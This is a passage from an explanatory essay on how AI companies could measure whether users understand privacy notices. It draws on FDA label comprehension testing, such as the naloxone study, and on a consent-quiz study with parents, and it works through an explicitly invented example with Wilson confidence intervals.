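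These numbers matter less when user testing is a development tool, as the guideline describes it. The company tests a few people, fixes whatever confused them and tests ten more. Twenty interviews are a good way to find serious faults in a notice, but a company that wants to claim that at least 80% of its users understand a fact needs a larger sample.

### The naloxone label

In 2018, the FDA applied its own method to a model label it had designed for naloxone, a drug that can reverse an opioid overdose. The agency wanted people to be able to buy naloxone without a prescription. It took on the work because manufacturers had described the need for consumer studies as a barrier, and it paid contractors to test the label. FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* reports the results for 710 people, 430 of whom were opioid users or their friends and family.

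Each person read the label, talked through how they would use naloxone on a friend, and then answered questions about other cases. The FDA had set eight targets, each at 80, 85 or 90%, depending on the stakes.

The label met six of them. It missed the other two:

| | Target | Answered acceptably | 95% confidence interval | Low-literacy readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% | 87.9 to 92.4% | 81.4% |
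| First three steps together (check the person, give a dose, call 911) | 85% | 81.1% | 78.0 to 83.9% | 67.5% |

More than 90% of people answered acceptably about calling 911, but the lower end of the interval was not above 90%. With 710 people, about 92% had to answer acceptably for the label to pass. Of the 69 people who failed, 44 would have called 911 only after waiting or depending on whether the person woke up. The other 25 did not mention calling.

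The FDA accepted the label anyway. Its reviewers noted that the marking had been strict and that some of the 69 mentioned 911 in later answers. People who already knew of naloxone, and so were more likely to use it, did better (92.5%). The reviewers also argued that giving naloxone without understanding the label perfectly was much better than not giving it. They advised manufacturers to try clearer wording about 911 but allowed them to keep the tested wording if nothing worked better.

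The argument about saving lives applied equally before the study, so it was a reason to set a lower target at the start. An AI company that used such an argument to excuse narrowly missing its own target would deserve suspicion. Still, because the FDA had set the target in advance, it had to identify the instruction that people missed and justify accepting the label.

The marking rules affected the result even more than the targets did. The study counted "acceptable" answers as well as fully correct ones. Asked what naloxone is for, 96.5% of people gave a correct or acceptable answer, but only 60.1% gave a fully correct one. If the FDA had counted only fully correct answers, the label would have met three of its eight targets. The combined measure seems to have had stricter rules than its parts, since 134 people failed it but the three separate steps had only 112 failures in total. A company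 should therefore publish its marking rules along with its targets before it tests anyone.

### Testing every user

The FDA's method tests a label on a sample of readers. A company could instead test each user and accept consent only from those who pass. Some privacy scholars argue for a standard of demonstrably informed consent, which would require anyone seeking consent to have evidence that the person meant to agree and understood the important terms.

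Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, tried this with 293 parents of children aged three to eight. The parents read the privacy policy of a children's learning website in one of six formats, then answered six questions from memory. The pass mark was 80%, so passing required five correct answers.

| Format | Passed at the first attempt |
|---|---|
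| Plain text | 17.4% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19.1% |
| Key terms highlighted, with explanatory notes | 20.8% |
| Plain text, then slides with a minimum viewing time | 41.7% |
| Highlighted text in six sections with a minimum viewing time | 30.6% |
| The same six sections, with explanatory notes | 14.5% |

Slides did best, but after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the only clear difference was between slides and the sections with notes. The advantage of slides over plain text is promising but unproven. The slides also presented the key terms as questions and answers, which may have prepared readers well for a quiz.

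In three of the formats, parents could consent whatever their score. Of the 110 who failed in those formats, 107 (97.3%) consented. They may have cared less than they would about an app their child used, because this was a paid study of an unfamiliar website. Still, their consent was not evidence that they had understood the policy. Their own opinion was not good evidence either, since parents agreed in about 85% of responses across all six formats that they had fully read the policy or understood its terms.

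In the other three formats, parents who failed had to review the material and try again, and could not consent if they failed twice. With slides, the most successful format, 20 of 48 parents passed on the first attempt and six more on the second. The remaining 22 could not consent.

Parents could also pass without understanding one important term, how disputes would be resolved. Only about a third correctly answered the question about it, the hardest of the six. The medicine tests avoid this problem by judging each fact separately.

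### A pass mark for the chatbot notice

The three-layer chatbot notice from earlier could go through a test like the FDA's. Suppose the company's main communication objective is that deleting a chat does not undo past training, which many people get wrong. The company shows the notice to 300 people, including 60 with low literacy, then takes it away and asks them about a case. The results are invented.

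In total, 264 people answer correctly, or 88%. Ma and colleagues used the Wilson method to calculate confidence intervals, which works well for samples of this size. If *p* is the share who answered correctly, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For all 300 people, this gives (0.8864 ± 0.0373) / 1.0128, or about 84 to 91%.

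| Readers | Correct | 95% confidence interval | Target of 80% | Target of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 264 of 300 (88%) | 84 to 91% | Pass | Fail |
| Low literacy | 45 of 60 (75%) | 63 to 84% | Fail | Fail |
| Everyone else | 219 of 240 (91%) | 87 to 94% | Pass | Pass |

The same notice passes at 80% and fails at 85%, so a company that chose its target after seeing the results could choose 80% to pass. It should set the target in advance, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do and whether the user could undo that harm. A target of 85 or 90% would suit a fact about deletion or staff access. The 30-day retention period might need no target, as with the FDA's less critical messages.

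Although the notice passed the 80% target overall, a quarter of low-literacy readers got the answer wrong. Their true rate of correct answers could still be 80% or higher, because the interval extends to 84%, but the company has not shown that the notice works for them. In a sample of 60 such readers, 55 (92%) would have to answer correctly for the group to clear an 80% target, whereas in a sample of 240, 205 (85%) would be enough. A company that wants to apply the same standard to low-literacy readers should therefore recruit more of them than their share of the population would suggest.

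The company should next look at why people were wrong. If they misunderstood "what a model has already learned", it could rewrite that sentence and test it on new readers. If no wording works, it could change the practice instead, for example by leaving training off unless users turn it on. Fewer people would then lose anything by misunderstanding the notice.

A separate target for each fact doesn't show how many people understand all of them. If 88% of readers understood each of the three facts in the top layer, the share who understood all three could be anywhere from 64% to 88%, depending on how often the same people made the mistakes. The company should report that share too, particularly if users need to combine the facts.

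### Teaching to the test

A company that knows which facts will be tested can write its notice around them and neglect everything else. Similarly, Ma and colleagues highlighted the statements that contained the quiz answers. Focusing on the tested facts is mostly good if they are the ones that matter most to users. It becomes a problem if the company chooses facts everyone already knows or asks questions anyone could answer.

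The European leaflet guideline has some safeguards against this. It forbids trivial questions written to ensure success, and calls for questions phrased differently from the leaflet so that people can't pass by matching words. It also advises companies not to avoid a medicine's serious safety issues. The manufacturer still decides what the key information is, but a regulator reviews the questions and answers before approving the leaflet. An AI company has no such reviewer for its privacy notice. It could publish its objectives and questions before the test, and invite a regulator or consumer group to add some of their own.

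Second attempts at a quiz have a similar weakness. About 65% of the parents who retook Ma and colleagues' quiz improved their scores, but they already knew the questions and which ones they had got wrong. Some may have just tried a different answer. A second attempt would be a better check if it tested the same fact with a new case.

### The burden on users

Quizzes take time and annoy people. In Ma and colleagues' study, 17.4% of parents who read plain text found the time a burden, compared with 43.6% of those who had sections, notes and a possible second attempt. Testing a sample avoids most of this. A five-minute test of 300 people takes 25 hours in total, while a one-minute quiz for each of 100 million users would take about 1.7 million hours.

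But a sample test can't show that ordinary users have read the notice. The parents given plain text spent a median of ten seconds on the policy and nearly two minutes on the quiz. The FDA also warns that comprehension studies do not predict behaviour, which it often evaluates in separate studies of people using the medicine. An AI company could similarly show its notice to new users who are free to ignore it and question a random sample a few days later. It could reserve compulsory questions for unusually sensitive steps, such as connecting a user's medical records.

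A pass also doesn't show whether any one user understood the notice. If 88% of readers understand a fact, 120,000 in every million do not, so a company shouldn't cite its test result to dismiss a complaint from someone who was misled.

### Readers who struggle

A compulsory quiz could shut out the people who most need the disclosure. Among Ma and colleagues' participants, 11.8% of those with a high-school education passed on the first attempt, compared with 32.1% of those with a graduate degree. These rates are approximate, since the figures by education average less than the overall pass rate and may omit some participants. A fairer quiz would let people who failed keep using the service, but would keep their chats out of training until they understood the setting and chose to change it.

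A company that runs a sample test may leave out weak readers. The Croatian instructions apply the 90% standard to "literate adults", although the European guideline advises including people who find written information difficult. The FDA wants results for low-literacy readers reported separately but sets no separate pass mark for them. In the naloxone study, FDA reviewers treated a gap of about ten percentage points as normal. An AI company could be stricter and also set a target for low-literacy readers. It should also have someone read the questions aloud, so that people who understood the notice don't fail by misreading a question.

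### Notices that change every month

AI companies revise their products and policies much more often than manufacturers change medicine labels, and they could not run a full test for every edit. Medicine regulators don't require a full test for every edit either. The FDA may ask for a new study after a substantive change, such as a new warning. European regulators sometimes accept a "bridging report", in which a company relies on an earlier test of a very similar leaflet. The HALMED instructions require evidence that the earlier leaflet passed, and recommend that both leaflets share a layout and writing style.

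An AI company could keep the wording of its top layer fixed while it revises the full policy. It would retest when a practice described in the top layer changed, or when it reworded a sentence about a key fact, since even a small edit can reverse the meaning. A new postal address in the full policy would need no test. Monthly changes to the company's training or deletion rules would require monthly tests, but users would also have to relearn the rules each month.
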